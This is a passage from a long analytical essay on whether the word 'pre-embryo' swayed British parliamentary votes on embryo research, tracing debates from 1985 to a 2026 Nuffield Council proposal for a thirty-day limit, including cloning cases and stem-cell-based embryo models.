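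Supporters of the research speculated just as freely as its opponents. Meacher, who complained of "science fiction nightmares", also foresaw cells from embryos repairing the heart, the brain or the liver in what "may be a distant future". Nobody called that a fantasy, and Mulkay presumed this was because there was no well-known kind of fiction in which such hopes come true. He thought the horror stories had probably weakened the opponents, who appeared to be repeating them, but he admitted that nobody could know for certain how this had affected the outcome.

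Mulkay's figures are good evidence against Edwards, whose theory requires many more references than they show. They are weaker evidence about votes. Ten remarks in five long debates cannot have moved many people directly, and judging whether Skeet lost support because he sounded like a film would require knowing what his listeners thought.

### The slippery slope

Skeet also asked about the limit itself: "Why should it not be extended to 20, 30 or 40 days?" This could be a logical point, that whatever justifies research at thirteen days will justify it at twenty, or a prediction that scientists will ask for more time and Parliament will give way, whether or not the reasons are good. Skeet seems to have meant the prediction, since he spoke of sliding from one piece of legislation to the next. Lord Mackay reported the same fear to the Lords, where some opponents preferred no research at all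 to a limit that might keep being extended. The Earl of Lauderdale had raised a more practical doubt in 1984, when he asked where the government would find enough inspectors able to tell an embryo of fourteen days from one of fifteen.

The Warnock Committee had refused to argue about the distant future, writing that it could "react only to what we knew, and what we could realistically foresee". Ministers in 1990 had a stronger reply, because the bill made several of the feared developments crimes. It prohibited human-animal hybrids made with human eggs or sperm, cloning by replacing an embryo's nucleus, and changes to an embryo's genetic structure, so anyone who feared cloning now had a reason to vote for it. When the Labour MP Patrick Duffy warned of a brave new world of eugenics, Dalyell asked the health minister to confirm that the reference was inappropriate, since the bill forbade any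 research that could lead there, and she did.

This was a good answer to the fear that scientists would act without control, but a weaker answer to Skeet, because a later Parliament can amend an earlier one's laws. Clarke assured members that allowing research for one purpose did not mean that they had "crossed some sort of rubicon". But his reply to Alton had left the limit with little protection in principle. If nothing morally decisive happens on the fourteenth day, and the streak is merely a logical place to stop, a future minister who wanted to allow a useful experiment could choose a different limit.

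### What the reviewers thought

Mulkay's book was well received. The sociologist Steve Fuller called it the definitive study of its subject, in remarks the publisher prints with Mulkay (1997). Franklin, reviewing it for Public Understanding of Science, found it "detailed, perceptive and thorough". Jon Turney, who taught science communication at University College London, gave a fuller assessment in Times Higher Education's *Fertile ground for debate* (1997). He admired Mulkay's ear for rhetoric, and he put the scientists' authority to define what was in their dishes first among their rhetorical advantages. He wrongly described "pre-embryo" as a term never heard before, since Grobstein had used it in print in 1979.

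Turney found one serious weakness, which was that Mulkay relied entirely on newspapers, official reports and Hansard. "A few well-chosen interviews", he thought, would have been worth the effort. He also found "sheer speculation" in places, particularly about recent decisions by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, though this does little to weaken the account of the 1980s. The lack of interviews matters a good deal to the claim about persuasion. More than forty members asked to speak on Powell's bill, but most of those who voted in 1985 and in 1990 cannot have spoken in the time available, so Mulkay had only other people's speeches as evidence of what persuaded them.

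Interviews would have helped, but perhaps less than Turney supposed. The scientists who spoke to Bigg played down their own part in the campaign, and politicians who had changed sides might have been just as tempted to make their reasons sound neater than they were. A letter or diary in which a politician explained the change at the time would be better evidence than a speech or a later recollection, but Mulkay's sources, as Turney describes them, included none.

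## How much the word itself decided

The strongest claims for the word's influence come from people who dislike it. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor call its arrival in 1985 "the moment when history changed". They think it is clear that many MPs who had opposed research "had been won over by the new word and the arguments behind it". But they credit the word and the arguments together, and the arguments alone could have persuaded the MPs.

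The word "pre-embryo" was distinct from the category and the limit that usually accompanied it. The category is the idea that an embryo without a primitive streak is a different kind of thing, with a weaker claim to protection. The limit is the rule that research stops at fourteen days. Clarke defended the category in 1990 while saying "early embryo", and Warnock proposed the limit while privately seeing no moral need for one. A speech that relied on the category is therefore not evidence that the word persuaded anyone.

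The size of the majorities roughly indicates how many votes the word would have had to change to decide the outcome. The Commons voted 364 to 193, so reversing the result would have required 86 members of the majority to change sides or 172 to stay away. Only several dozen members had switched from Powell's side since 1985, so the word would probably have had to account for all of these switches and a good many other votes as well. Most of the 1990 majority had not voted on Powell's bill at all, which counts against Ferrer Colomer and Pastor's belief that "basically the same people" opposed research in 1984 and voted for it in 1990.

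### Where the word was missing

In July 1990, three months after the Commons vote, Lord Kennet asked the government about the consent forms that the Interim Licensing Authority was proposing to clinics. Patients had to complete a form before researchers could use their embryos, which the authority's wording called "pre-embryos". Kennet asked whether ministers were content with this "neologism", which he said the Warnock Committee, the Medical Research Council and their own health department had all chosen not to use. Baroness Hooper, a junior health minister, replied in one sentence that the wording was for the authority to decide.

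Kennet's list is a strong argument against the word, because the committee that proposed the law, the department responsible for it and the main public funder of the research had all done without the term. But the funder, the Medical Research Council, was more closely connected with the term than he implied. Although it avoided the word in its own name, it sponsored the authority, which used it. The council had helped to set up the authority and had published the authority's first report, which included an annex explaining the term.

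Parliament sided with the scientists on what research to allow, but it adopted their opponents' terminology. It could have introduced "pre-embryo" in clause 1 of the bill, which the Commons debated on 20 June 1990 and which dealt with the "meaning of 'embryo', 'gamete' and associated expressions", according to Hansard's *Clause 1* (1990). In the Act as passed, "embryo" means a live human embryo once fertilisation is complete, and includes an egg still being fertilised. British law therefore recognises no stage between fertilisation and the embryo.

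The word was also missing from the question that ministers put to MPs. Hansard records Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House, describing the issue as whether to allow research "within closely defined limits" or prohibit it altogether. An MP who accepted that description could choose between them without any opinion about the prefix "pre-".

Kennet's question points to patients, who are more likely than MPs to have been swayed by the word, if anyone was. By 1990 MPs had had four years to hear attacks on "pre-embryo" as a trick, but a patient signing a form in a clinic probably had not heard them. Lee Silver, an American geneticist who supported embryo research, later wrote that IVF practitioners had embraced the term for reasons that were "political, not scientific". He imagined a doctor using it to calm a patient who was uneasy about freezing embryos. Showing that the word changed patients'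 decisions would require comparing patients given different forms.

### The promise of testing embryos

Many people at the time gave the credit to a medical advance. In preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), an embryologist removes one or more cells from an embryo in the laboratory and tests them for a genetic disease. A doctor then transfers only embryos that appear free of it. Robert Winston's team at the Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancy after such a test five days before the Commons vote. The team had treated five couples at risk of passing on diseases that mainly affect boys. It took one cell from each three-day embryo and looked for DNA from the Y chromosome, which only males have. Two of the women became pregnant with twins.

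Winston thought this had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) quote the remark in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, which traces how the technique and the politics affected each other. The paper that reported the pregnancies had "human preimplantation embryos" in its title, so the campaign's most celebrated result reached the public without the disputed word.

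Opponents evidently took the news seriously. The day after the announcement, the Conservative MP Ann Winterton proposed a motion complaining about press reports that a ban on research would prevent such testing. According to the House of Commons' *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (1990), nine members signed the motion, which pointed out that clinics could still obtain licences to check whether an embryo was suitable for transfer. Winterton was right about the bill, but tests have to be developed before clinics can use them. In 1985 a health department official, Roy Cunningham, had warned Powell that his own bill would allow doctors to test embryos but might forbid the further research needed to make the tests work.

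The pregnancies cannot explain the whole result, because the Lords had approved research by a wide margin ten weeks before the announcement. The hope of preventing genetic disease was much older. Theodosiou and Johnson found that in the debate of February 1985, ten of the eleven speakers who supported research mentioned this hope and ten of the thirteen opponents replied to it, which corrects Mulkay's description of it as a minor feature of the early debates. The correction makes the later change harder to explain by medical benefits alone, because supporters had already used their best argument and lost heavily.

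The promise did become more believable. In an article submitted in July 1984, McLaren wrote that doctors could consider testing embryos only "as a last resort". In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she and a colleague wrote in Nature that the means were "almost to hand". No laboratory breakthrough in those eight months explains the change. Theodosiou and Johnson conclude that the threat of a ban gave scientists a reason to pursue a technique they had neglected, and that Powell added to the pressure by demanding to know which projects his bill would stop.

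Powell's approval of testing also divided his own side. The chairman of the Association of Lawyers for the Defence of the Unborn told Powell he could no longer support a bill under which doctors could discard embryos with genetic defects. Another ally, the Order of Christian Unity, warned that the bill would not protect embryos effectively. The term "pre-embryo" did not divide them in this way, since opponents of every kind could join in attacking it.

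The best figures on public opinion also concern disease. In April 1985 the polling company Marplan found that 32 per cent of people supported embryo research. When it asked the opponents whether they would favour research that would help to eliminate genetic diseases, nearly half changed their minds, which raised support to 51 per cent. The wording favoured support by taking the benefit for granted, and people sometimes shift just because an interviewer asks them again. Still, the offer of a benefit moved a large share of the opponents without a new name for the embryo. There is no comparable figure for the effect of the word "pre-embryo".

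### Organisation and delay

Johnson, one of the two historians of PGD, was also a campaigner. In late 1984 he and two Cambridge colleagues, Peter Braude and Hester Pratt, began writing to MPs and newspapers to defend a five-year research programme that a ban would have ended. He therefore has an interest in showing that the campaign mattered, although he and Theodosiou rely mostly on dated letters, memos and Hansard.

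Their documents show an amateur lobbying effort becoming professional. The Cambridge group began working with Joanna Chambers, who ran the Birth Control Campaign and already knew how Westminster worked. After the defeat in February 1985, the Medical Research Council assigned a staff member to help with the lobbying. On the day in June when Powell's bill ran out of time, MPs presented thirteen petitions against it with 4,065 signatures in total, still a tiny number compared with the signatures on the petition in its favour.

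Progress, launched that November, soon had support from disability charities including Mencap and Sense. A briefing it sent to every MP in January 1988 gave five lines to treating infertility and twenty-eight to "preventing handicap", which shows the argument the lobbyists expected to win votes. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), which grew out of the campaign, says that this work "culminated in" the 1990 Act, though an organisation will tend to think well of its own origins.

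The opponents also organised, but not always well. The member who complained about the plastic foetuses on the day of the vote told the House that MPs' secretaries had opened the parcels, and that some of these women had recently had miscarriages. We can't tell from Hansard whether the parcels lost the opponents any votes, but they were unlikely to win over undecided MPs.

The government's delay in legislating mattered because it gave every other cause time to operate. Even Ferrer Colomer and Pastor, who put great weight on the word, list the delay among the main reasons for the result. In those years the lobby organised, the voluntary authority built up a record, and many babies were born through IVF. Ministers could also offer MPs a permanent regulator. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff who carry out PGD, describes the creation of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology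 Authority as crucial to the passage of the Act, because it let the public hold researchers to account.

Even with these causes, the category was still needed. A letter from the mother of a dying child is a powerful reason to permit research, but only for a reader who already thinks that scientists may use up an embryo for someone else's sake. Members who were moved by such letters must have believed, however vaguely, that a few cells had a weaker claim than the child. The lobby managed to present that belief and the medical promise together. For this reason, Bigg follows the term "pre-embryo" and the development of PGD through the same years, as parts of one case that biology could serve goals most people shared. Because the causes were combined, we can't determine how many votes to attribute to each. We also can't tell how much the name mattered, since a person could hold the belief without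 it.

### The Netherlands and the United States

Comparing Britain with other countries gives a rough check on these explanations. Kirejczyk (1999), in *Parliamentary cultures and human embryos*, compared the British and Dutch debates and found that some arguments were similar but the outcomes were very different. Dutch governments drafted several bills on embryos but withdrew each one before it reached Parliament.

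Part of the reason was abortion, which Dutch politicians had fought over for nearly eighteen years before liberalising the law. *'Quiet as lambs'* (McLauchlan, MacCormick and Park, 2010) reports Kirejczyk's finding that almost everyone involved wanted to avoid repeating that fight. Religious and secular parties refrained from describing embryos as persons, and a divided coalition reached what agreement it could by discussing public health. British ministers handled division more easily, by writing two alternative clauses and letting Parliament choose.

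Conservatives voted on both sides in 1990, and their party survived the disagreement because a free vote did not require them to agree. McLauchlan and colleagues also repeat a claim that the word "pre-embryo" saved the party from splitting, but it would have survived whatever name the scientists had chosen.

The Dutch eventually passed a law, in force since 2002, that includes a fourteen-day limit, as PET's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads* explains. The law's English text, *Embryos Act* (2019), defines an embryo as a cell or group of cells "with the capacity to develop into a human being". That definition emphasises the embryo's potential, as opponents of research usually do. Dutch lawmakers nevertheless permitted research on spare embryos within the limit, though they prohibited the creation of embryos for research. A legislature can evidently reach much of the British result even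 with a definition that favours the opponents' view.

In the United States, by contrast, the word was well established but there was no settlement. The American Fertility Society used "preembryo" in its reports of 1986 and 1990. The term soon came before a court in Davis v. Davis, in which a divorced couple in Tennessee disputed what should happen to their frozen embryos. The French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, who had told MPs in London in 1985 that PGD could not work, testified that there was no such thing as a pre-embryo. The trial judge accepted his view in 1989 and found that the embryos were human beings.

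In 1992 the Tennessee Supreme Court rejected that finding. It relied on the society's report, adopted the word, and held that preembryos are neither persons nor property but deserve special respect because of their potential. This is the clearest case of an official decision about status using the term. Yet the court acknowledged that the distinction between an embryo and a preembryo did not decide the case. It ruled for the former husband because it gave his wish not to become a father more weight than his former wife's wish to donate the embryos to another couple.

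The ruling did not settle the matter nationally. The federal government had not funded any research on human embryos since 1980, when it let the Ethics Advisory Board lapse. Congress removed that obstacle in 1993, and the following year an expert panel, which used the term "preimplantation embryo", recommended funding research on embryos up to fourteen days. From 1996 Congress barred federal money for any research that destroys embryos.

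These comparisons are loose, because the United States and the Netherlands differed from Britain in more than their use of the term. Americans, for example, were arguing mainly about public money, while British MPs were deciding whether to make the research a crime. But the comparisons do rule out the strongest claims for the term. It was not enough to win the argument in Washington, and Dutch lawmakers set a fourteen-day limit without writing it into their law.

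The Danish case suggests that a definition attracts votes when it serves a purpose politicians already have. McLauchlan and colleagues describe how Danish politicians in the 1980s agreed to define human life as beginning at conception. Socialist parties supported this because they thought it would strengthen society's defences against scientists who wanted control over reproduction.

### Why scientists stopped using it

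Use of the word declined soon after the British vote. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority dropped it, which disappointed Howard Jones, who had helped choose it in America. In 2001 a task force of the European fertility specialists' society said it preferred "embryo" because people had sometimes taken "pre-embryo" as a sign of "a wish to lessen the symbolic value of this entity". The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists used the term in 1994 but had switched to "embryo" by 2006.

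Ferrer Colomer and Pastor infer that scientists discarded the word because it had served its purpose. That could be true of Britain, but it does not fit the United States, where the American panel dropped the term in 1994, during a fight its side had not won. Two of its members later gave different reasons. Carol Tauer pointed to the animal researchers' objection that the word was imprecise, while Ronald Green wrote that the panel wanted a more neutral name to avoid criticism from anti-abortion groups. Green's account suggests that the panel dropped the word because it had become a liability, not because it had succeeded.

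The licensing authority was still using the word in the summer of 1990, although Ferrer Colomer and Pastor write that in Britain it "disappeared almost faster than it had appeared" after the guidelines of 1985. Their claim also weakens their own case, since a word that disappeared so quickly could hardly have been decisive five years later.

McLaren's former collaborators who spoke to Bigg disowned what Bigg calls the "relativistic biological case they helped invent". Their memories are little evidence of why MPs voted as they did, but they help to explain why so few people still defended the term "pre-embryo". Someone who claims only to have reported facts will not want to be associated with a term that is famous for persuading people.

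Braude (2001) still defended the term "pre-embryo" in *Preimplantation genetic diagnosis and embryo research*, calling it important and regretting that some fellow scientists had dismissed it as invalid or unnecessary. He thought they had not understood how useful it was to people "struggling with developmental concepts". He meant it as a teaching aid for non-embryologists, and in the rest of the article, written for biologists, he used "embryo" for the same stage.

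On the evidence, "pre-embryo" was little more than a convenient label that helped some people grasp the category and gave others a comfortable way to express a view they already held. It may have won a few votes, but it also gave opponents a grievance they used for years. Parliament would very probably have passed the same law if the licensing authority had settled on "early embryo" in 1985, but it might well not have done so if nobody had persuaded members that the first two weeks were different, whatever the term used.

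## New entities and a proposed thirty-day limit

In 1990, MPs defined the embryo by fertilisation and counted its age from the day an embryologist mixed egg and sperm. Those rules covered everything scientists could make at the time. Dolly the sheep, born near Edinburgh in July 1996, developed from an unfertilised egg.

### Cloned embryos

Dolly's makers had removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg and fused the egg with an udder cell from an adult sheep. The fused cell divided and grew like a fertilised egg. Biologists call this method cell nuclear replacement, and there was no obvious reason it would not work in humans.

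The 1990 Act's ban on cloning did not cover this method, because it applied to replacing the nucleus of an embryo, and Dolly's makers had replaced the nucleus of an egg. It was also doubtful whether the product counted as an embryo, since no sperm had fertilised it. On a literal reading of the Act, a scientist could clone a human embryo without a licence, keep it alive past the fourteenth day and place it in a womb.

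The question became practical early in 2001, when Parliament widened the purposes of embryo research to include the study of serious disease. Scientists hoped to clone embryos from patients and extract stem cells, which can turn into many other kinds of cell. *The politics of cloning* describes how speakers in the parliamentary debates regularly invoked the patients who might benefit and the couples whose spare embryos researchers would need. Ministers assumed that the 1990 Act already covered cloned embryos.

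Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion political party, asked the High Court to declare that the legal definition of an embryo did not include cloned embryos. The Alliance itself regarded a cloned embryo as a human being, but if he won, Parliament would have to reconsider cloning. In November 2001 the judge agreed with him, holding that including cloned embryos would mean rewriting the definition. Within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo not created by fertilisation. The Court of Appeal then reversed the judge's decision, and in March 2003 the House of Lords unanimously upheld the reversal in R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health.

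Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, read the definition in light of Parliament's aim, which was to control the creation and use of live human embryos outside the body. In 1990 everyone assumed that fertilisation was the only way to make one, so the words about fertilisation settled when an egg becomes an embryo, not which embryos the Act covers. He gave the example of a statute about dogs, which a judge could never apply to cats but could apply to an animal that people began to regard as a dog only after the statute was passed. He thought a cloned embryo was the same kind of thing as a fertilised one, which Quintavalle was badly placed to deny, and that Parliament could not sensibly have meant to regulate only one of them.

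The Act still counted the fourteen days from the mixing of the gametes, which does not happen in cloning. A cloned embryo reached its limit when the primitive streak appeared, but under the Act's wording the fixed count of days that Warnock had valued did not apply to it. In 2008 Parliament removed fertilisation from the main definition of an embryo and started the count on "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began". It also allowed licensed research, within the same fourteen days, on embryos that combine human and animal material. Ministers first called these "inter-species embryos", then settled on "human admixed embryos", a term that put "human" first.

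In Quintavalle's case, unlike in the quarrel over "pre-embryo", the side that favoured research argued that a cloned cell was an embryo, and an anti-abortion party disputed this. The Act let scientists use embryos if they had a licence, so calling a cloned cell an embryo both regulated the work and allowed it under licence.

### Embryo models and what to call them

Even after 2008, the law was based on the assumption that an embryo starts from an egg. Scientists can now grow embryo models from stem cells, without egg or sperm. If the cells receive the right chemical signals, they organize themselves into a structure that resembles an embryo at a particular stage.

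The names for these structures vary. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) uses "embryoid", but also lists "artificial embryos", "synthetic entities with embryo-like features" and names for particular kinds, such as blastoids, which imitate the blastocyst. In June 2023 two laboratories announced more complete human models, which newspapers called "synthetic embryos". The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, objected that the structures were "neither synthetic nor embryos". It preferred "stem cell-based embryo model", now the usual term in British policy.

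A "synthetic embryo" is an artificially made embryo, so a reader would expect embryo law to apply to it. A "model" of an embryo is a representation, which nobody needs a licence to study. "Embryoid" means only that the thing is like an embryo, which leaves the matter more open. The prefix in "pre-embryo" made a similar difference, but the scientists have a better case this time. McLaren and her colleagues were renaming something that most people already called an embryo, whereas an embryo model has a different origin, and the models of 2021 could not develop into a fetus. However, the more closely a model behaves like an embryo, the more useful it is to science and the weaker the case for calling it only a model.

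The fourteen-day limit does not suit these structures well. Matthews and colleagues explain that a model does not have to pass through each stage in turn. It can imitate events of about the seventeenth day after less than fourteen days in culture, without ever forming a primitive streak, so a limit based on either the number of days or the streak would not end the experiment at the intended point.

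In 2021 the stem cell society divided the models into two classes. Integrated models contain counterparts of the embryo and of the tissues that support it, such as the future placenta, and might develop further as a whole. Non-integrated models lack some of these parts. The society asked for specialised ethical review of work on integrated models, but scientists working on non-integrated models mostly only had to report their work.

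In the 1980s, defenders of "pre-embryo" had argued that the embryo was not there yet because most early cells go to the placenta and membranes. The society reversed this argument, treating the presence of those tissues as a reason for more caution because nothing can develop very far without them. Both arguments are reasonable, but it is hard to hold both, since supporting tissue would then make a model more like an embryo and a blastocyst less like one.

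Scientists kept building models that fell between the two classes, and a model could gain missing parts if someone added other cells. In 2025 the society dropped the distinction. It now asks for some form of oversight of every three-dimensional model, and for each experiment to have a scientific rationale and a defined end. It forbids putting a human model into a human or animal womb, or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive.

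In July 2024 the Progress Educational Trust (PET) and the University of Cambridge published a voluntary code of practice for work on embryo models. Under the code, a committee reviews projects, and researchers justify an end point for each experiment instead of following a single limit. Like the Voluntary Licensing Authority of 1985, the code came before any law.

That November the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2024), an independent body that advises on the ethics of biology and medicine, called for a law to distinguish embryo models from embryos and ban the transfer of a model into a person or animal. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* explains that the council also wanted to prevent scientists from developing models capable of pain or awareness, if that ever became possible. Sandy Starr, PET's deputy director, replied that the charity would consider the longer-term proposals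 but that its "immediate priority" was to put the code into effect, according to PET's *Governance and law reform proposals for stem-cell-based embryo models*. No American law specifies "when a replica stops being a replica" either, according to McKay (2026) in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*.

In 2023, the biologist Nicolas Rivron and four colleagues proposed in the journal Cell to define an embryo as a group of human cells that, together with whatever performs the functions of the placenta and the womb, has the potential to form a fetus. An embryo model with that potential would be an embryo, whatever its makers called it, but a hydatidiform mole would not, although it grows from a fertilised egg.

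This definition has the advantage that a scientist cannot escape it by choosing another name. But every set of rules forbids the obvious test, which is to put a human model into a womb and see what happens. Rivron and colleagues suggested indirect tests, including whether equivalent models made from animal cells produce live animals. In 2023 Chinese scientists transferred monkey models into female monkeys, and a few of the females showed early signs of pregnancy that soon faded. Success in monkeys would be strong evidence about human models, though not proof.

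A definition based on potential might also remove protection from things that now have it. Many IVF embryos have chromosome defects that prevent them from developing into a fetus, and a researcher could argue that these were never embryos and needed no licence. Dutch law is open to the same argument because it already defines an embryo by its capacity to develop into a human being. If the definition applies to kinds rather than individuals, somebody still has to say which kind a damaged embryo belongs to, which the definition was supposed to settle. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, introduces another ethical framework, from Naomi Moris, one of Rivron's co-authors, and her colleagues. Starr's title question is more useful to a regulator, because people can agree that a capacity for pain matters without agreeing on whether something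 that has it is an embryo.

### From fourteen days to twenty-eight

The fourteen-day limit began to restrict research in 2016. Teams in New York and Cambridge kept human embryos alive in a dish for twelve to thirteen days, and found that the embryos continued to organise themselves without maternal tissue. Both teams ended their experiments by the fourteenth day or the first sign of the primitive streak. British law required the Cambridge team to stop. The United States had no such law, and Matthews and colleagues write that the New York team stopped out of respect for an international norm.

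Some scientists immediately asked for more time, but Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the Cambridge team, thought the limit should stay until there had been a more rigorous debate. Warnock argued for keeping it on tactical grounds, warning in The Observer that opponents would use any attempt at an extension to jeopardize all embryo research. She suggested that researchers first make full use of the days they already had. Her suggestion had some merit, since almost nobody had yet studied an embryo in its second week.

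Other critics thought an extension would show that the limit had never meant anything. Calum MacKellar, of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics, wrote in 2016 that Britain could not keep allowing itself to "prohibit what is useless and legalise what becomes useful". Hank Greely, a Stanford lawyer who is generally relaxed about new biotechnology, argued that lines are needed even where there are no natural ones, and saw no acceptable line after fourteen days. Biopolitical Times' *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes both. Matthews and colleagues also worry that people will have less reason to believe scientists' next promise if scientists abandon a compromise once it starts to restrict their work.

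MacKellar's charge is strong against anyone who defended fourteen days as the point at which an individual begins. On that argument, a twenty-day embryo is already an individual, and the prospect of useful knowledge does not change that. The charge is weaker against someone like Clarke, who thought in 1990 that an embryo's claims grow gradually and that researchers need an important purpose. Someone with that view weighs the embryo's claims against the value of the research, and the balance can shift if the research becomes more valuable. But this weighing does not itself set a limit, so supporters of an extension still need a reason for one.

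In 2021 the stem cell society removed research beyond fourteen days from its list of prohibited work without setting another time limit. *Weekly reads* (2025), a blog post by a long-standing member of the society, called it "unnecessarily risky" to leave things open-ended. Most later proposals have been for a limit of twenty-eight days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority recommended that limit in 2024, and its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the decision at PET's annual conference. According to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, the authority would consider longer experiments case by case. Parliament would have to delete or change the reference to the primitive streak, because every embryo of twenty-eight days has passed that stage.

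The usual argument for twenty-eight days has two parts. First, scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks, when the organs begin to form. They can study later development in tissue that women donate after abortions, but few abortions take place as early as the third week. Second, the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finishes closing at about the twenty-eighth day. A group of experts quoted in *Weekly reads* described a route to the new limit in *Nature* in 2025 and suggested the tube's closure as a clear place to stop.

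In 1984, defenders of the primitive streak as a limit said that before it appeared there was no individual for research to harm. Hardly anyone says that an embryo acquires moral status when its neural tube closes, and an embryo of that age certainly cannot feel anything, whether or not the tube has closed. The closure matters to scientists mainly because it sometimes fails, which causes spina bifida and other serious defects. Its merit as a limit is that an embryologist can see it. Matthews and colleagues say that any biological event used as a limit must be easy to identify without disturbing the experiment.

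### The Nuffield report and its public dialogue

In December 2026 the Nuffield Council, which had been working on the question since early 2025 with a grant from Wellcome, published a report recommending that Parliament extend the limit to thirty days. Scientists who supported the proposal defended the number by pointing to what they could learn in the extra time. Norah Fogarty, a developmental biologist at King's College London, said that thirty days would let researchers watch the stages at which congenital conditions arise. She did not suggest that the embryo's standing changes on the thirtieth day. A scientist studying why a neural tube has failed to close, for example, could use a day or two after it should have closed. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomed the extension on condition of "robust review and oversight", and stressed how little anyone understands about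 the period when the embryo becomes patterned and its organs start to form. Both comments appeared in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*.

The council consulted the public extensively. An earlier dialogue, part of a research programme that Wellcome also funded, had involved 70 people for more than fifteen hours (Babraham Institute, 2023). Its organisers recommended talking to more people from more communities. The council's project therefore began with conversations among 135 people, chosen because medical research usually overlooks people like them or because they had relevant personal experience. A citizens' summit of 110 people followed in early 2026.

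The polling company Ipsos recruited the summit's members from its standing panel to reflect the British population. They met six times, four of them online, and spent 25 hours on the subject, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026). They learned about embryos, regulation and alternatives such as embryo models, then discussed what should happen to the limit. They also listened to fictional scenes set in possible futures. In one of the nine recordings in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, a Christian father and his daughter disagree about embryo research at the kitchen table. In another, a woman and her aunt, a doctor, talk on a park bench about research into repeated miscarriage.

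Fogarty thought the summit was about as large as such exercises normally are. Its size would be a serious weakness in an opinion poll, but the summit was meant to find out what ordinary people think once they have had time to consider the matter, which no poll can measure. Still, people who have just spent 25 hours learning about a subject hold views that depend heavily on what their teachers told them.

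The sharpest criticism on this point came from Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo. She told the Science Media Centre that the participants had been moved by the promise of future benefits, which they knew about because scientists had told them. Scientists had once also promised, she said, that embryonic stem cells would cure all manner of diseases. She pointed out that scientists are "the ones making the promises" and also have the most to gain. She wondered whether the fourteen-day limit had ever been a moral constraint, or only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". If morality in such matters is only public opinion, she argued, it is all the more important that the public gets accurate and unbiased information.

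The council's records give her some support. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule* lists the sixteen members of the independent group that the council appointed to oversee the dialogue. Most were not embryologists; they included a historian as chair, lawyers, a sociologist and an adviser on faith. But one was Marta Shahbazi, the first author of the Cambridge paper of 2016, and three others worked in embryology, stem cell biology or reproductive medicine. When the group reviewed the draft materials in January, its first suggestion was to add more specific information about the benefits of research beyond fourteen days, according to the minutes, *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 4* (2026). Fogarty and Lovell-Badge, who praised the final report, had both checked a draft of the council's scientific briefing, *The 14-day rule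 for embryo research* (2025), according to its acknowledgements. PET's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports that, while the review was under way, the council's director, Danielle Hamm, warned that Britain risked "falling behind" in fertility research if its rules did not keep up.

None of this amounts to rigging. Somebody who understands embryos has to check a briefing about them, and nearly all such people in Britain would like more time to study embryos. The overseers also asked for more history of the Warnock debates, careful treatment of religious views, and labels on the drawing of the embryo to show the developing heart and brain, which would have been unlikely to help a campaign for research on older embryos. The minutes in *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) show that in April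 they advised that the report include the views of people who wanted a lower limit or none. They also asked whether participants had changed their minds during the process, and why. The answer would be the best available test of Smajdor's suspicion, because if most people already favoured an extension when they arrived, the scientists' promises can't have had much effect.

Her history is also a little one-sided. Campaigners in the 1980s promised that embryo research would let couples avoid passing on genetic diseases, and within a few years it did. Stem cell treatments have taken much longer, but in a trial reported in 2025, ten of twelve people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving cells grown from an embryonic line. Promises from people with a stake in the research deserve skepticism, and the record suggests a lot of it for cures and less for diagnosis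 and basic knowledge. Much of what researchers hope to get from the third and fourth weeks is basic knowledge, such as why an embryo fails at twenty days, which would not by itself prevent a miscarriage.

Embryo models complicate the promise further. If they accurately imitate the third and fourth weeks of development, scientists can learn much of what they want without older embryos. Scientists reply that they cannot judge a model's accuracy until they have compared it with a real embryo of the same age. That is a good argument for some research after fourteen days, but it would justify a limited number of comparisons more easily than a general extension.

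People who oppose all embryo research object regardless of these details. The Christian Institute's *Scientists back longer experimentation on unborn babies* reports that Anthony McCarthy, of the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, responded to an earlier proposal by calling it "morally obtuse" to create and destroy human persons partly to prevent miscarriage. His colleague Antonia Tully objected to the language, as opponents had in the 1980s, and called the phrase "study the unexplored secrets of early human development" a euphemism for experimentation.

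Names have mattered little in the rest of this debate. No prominent figure has coined a term for the embryo between fourteen and thirty days, and it is hard to see what the term could be, since by the end of that period the embryo has already formed a primitive streak and has a beating heart. Supporters of an extension speak of embryos and argue from the benefits of research. Those benefits explain why anyone wants to move the limit, but they can't show where it should go, because there would be more to learn at forty days too. The choice of limit can rest partly on the stage of development, but the remainder of the case has to rest mostly on public consent. Hamm said when the review began that the fundamental ethical considerations "may be largely unchanged" since 1990, and that advances in science and "changing social norms" could affect how people weigh them.

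Consent of this kind can justify a law to people who might have accepted either answer, but not to someone who believes that the embryo is a person. Clarke's speech in 1990 could not do that either. The consent also lasts only until people change their minds. Thirty days was one of the extensions that Sir Trevor Skeet foresaw in 1988. His prediction has not yet come true, because the council can only advise and the Act still sets the limit at fourteen days.

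## When a definition settles a question of value

People who want to extend the fourteen-day limit have argued their case using the older term, "embryo". Critics of "pre-embryo" thought that scientists in the 1980s had instead used a definition to reach a conclusion they should have argued for. Most definitions can't do that, so whether the critics were right depends on what kind of definition this was.

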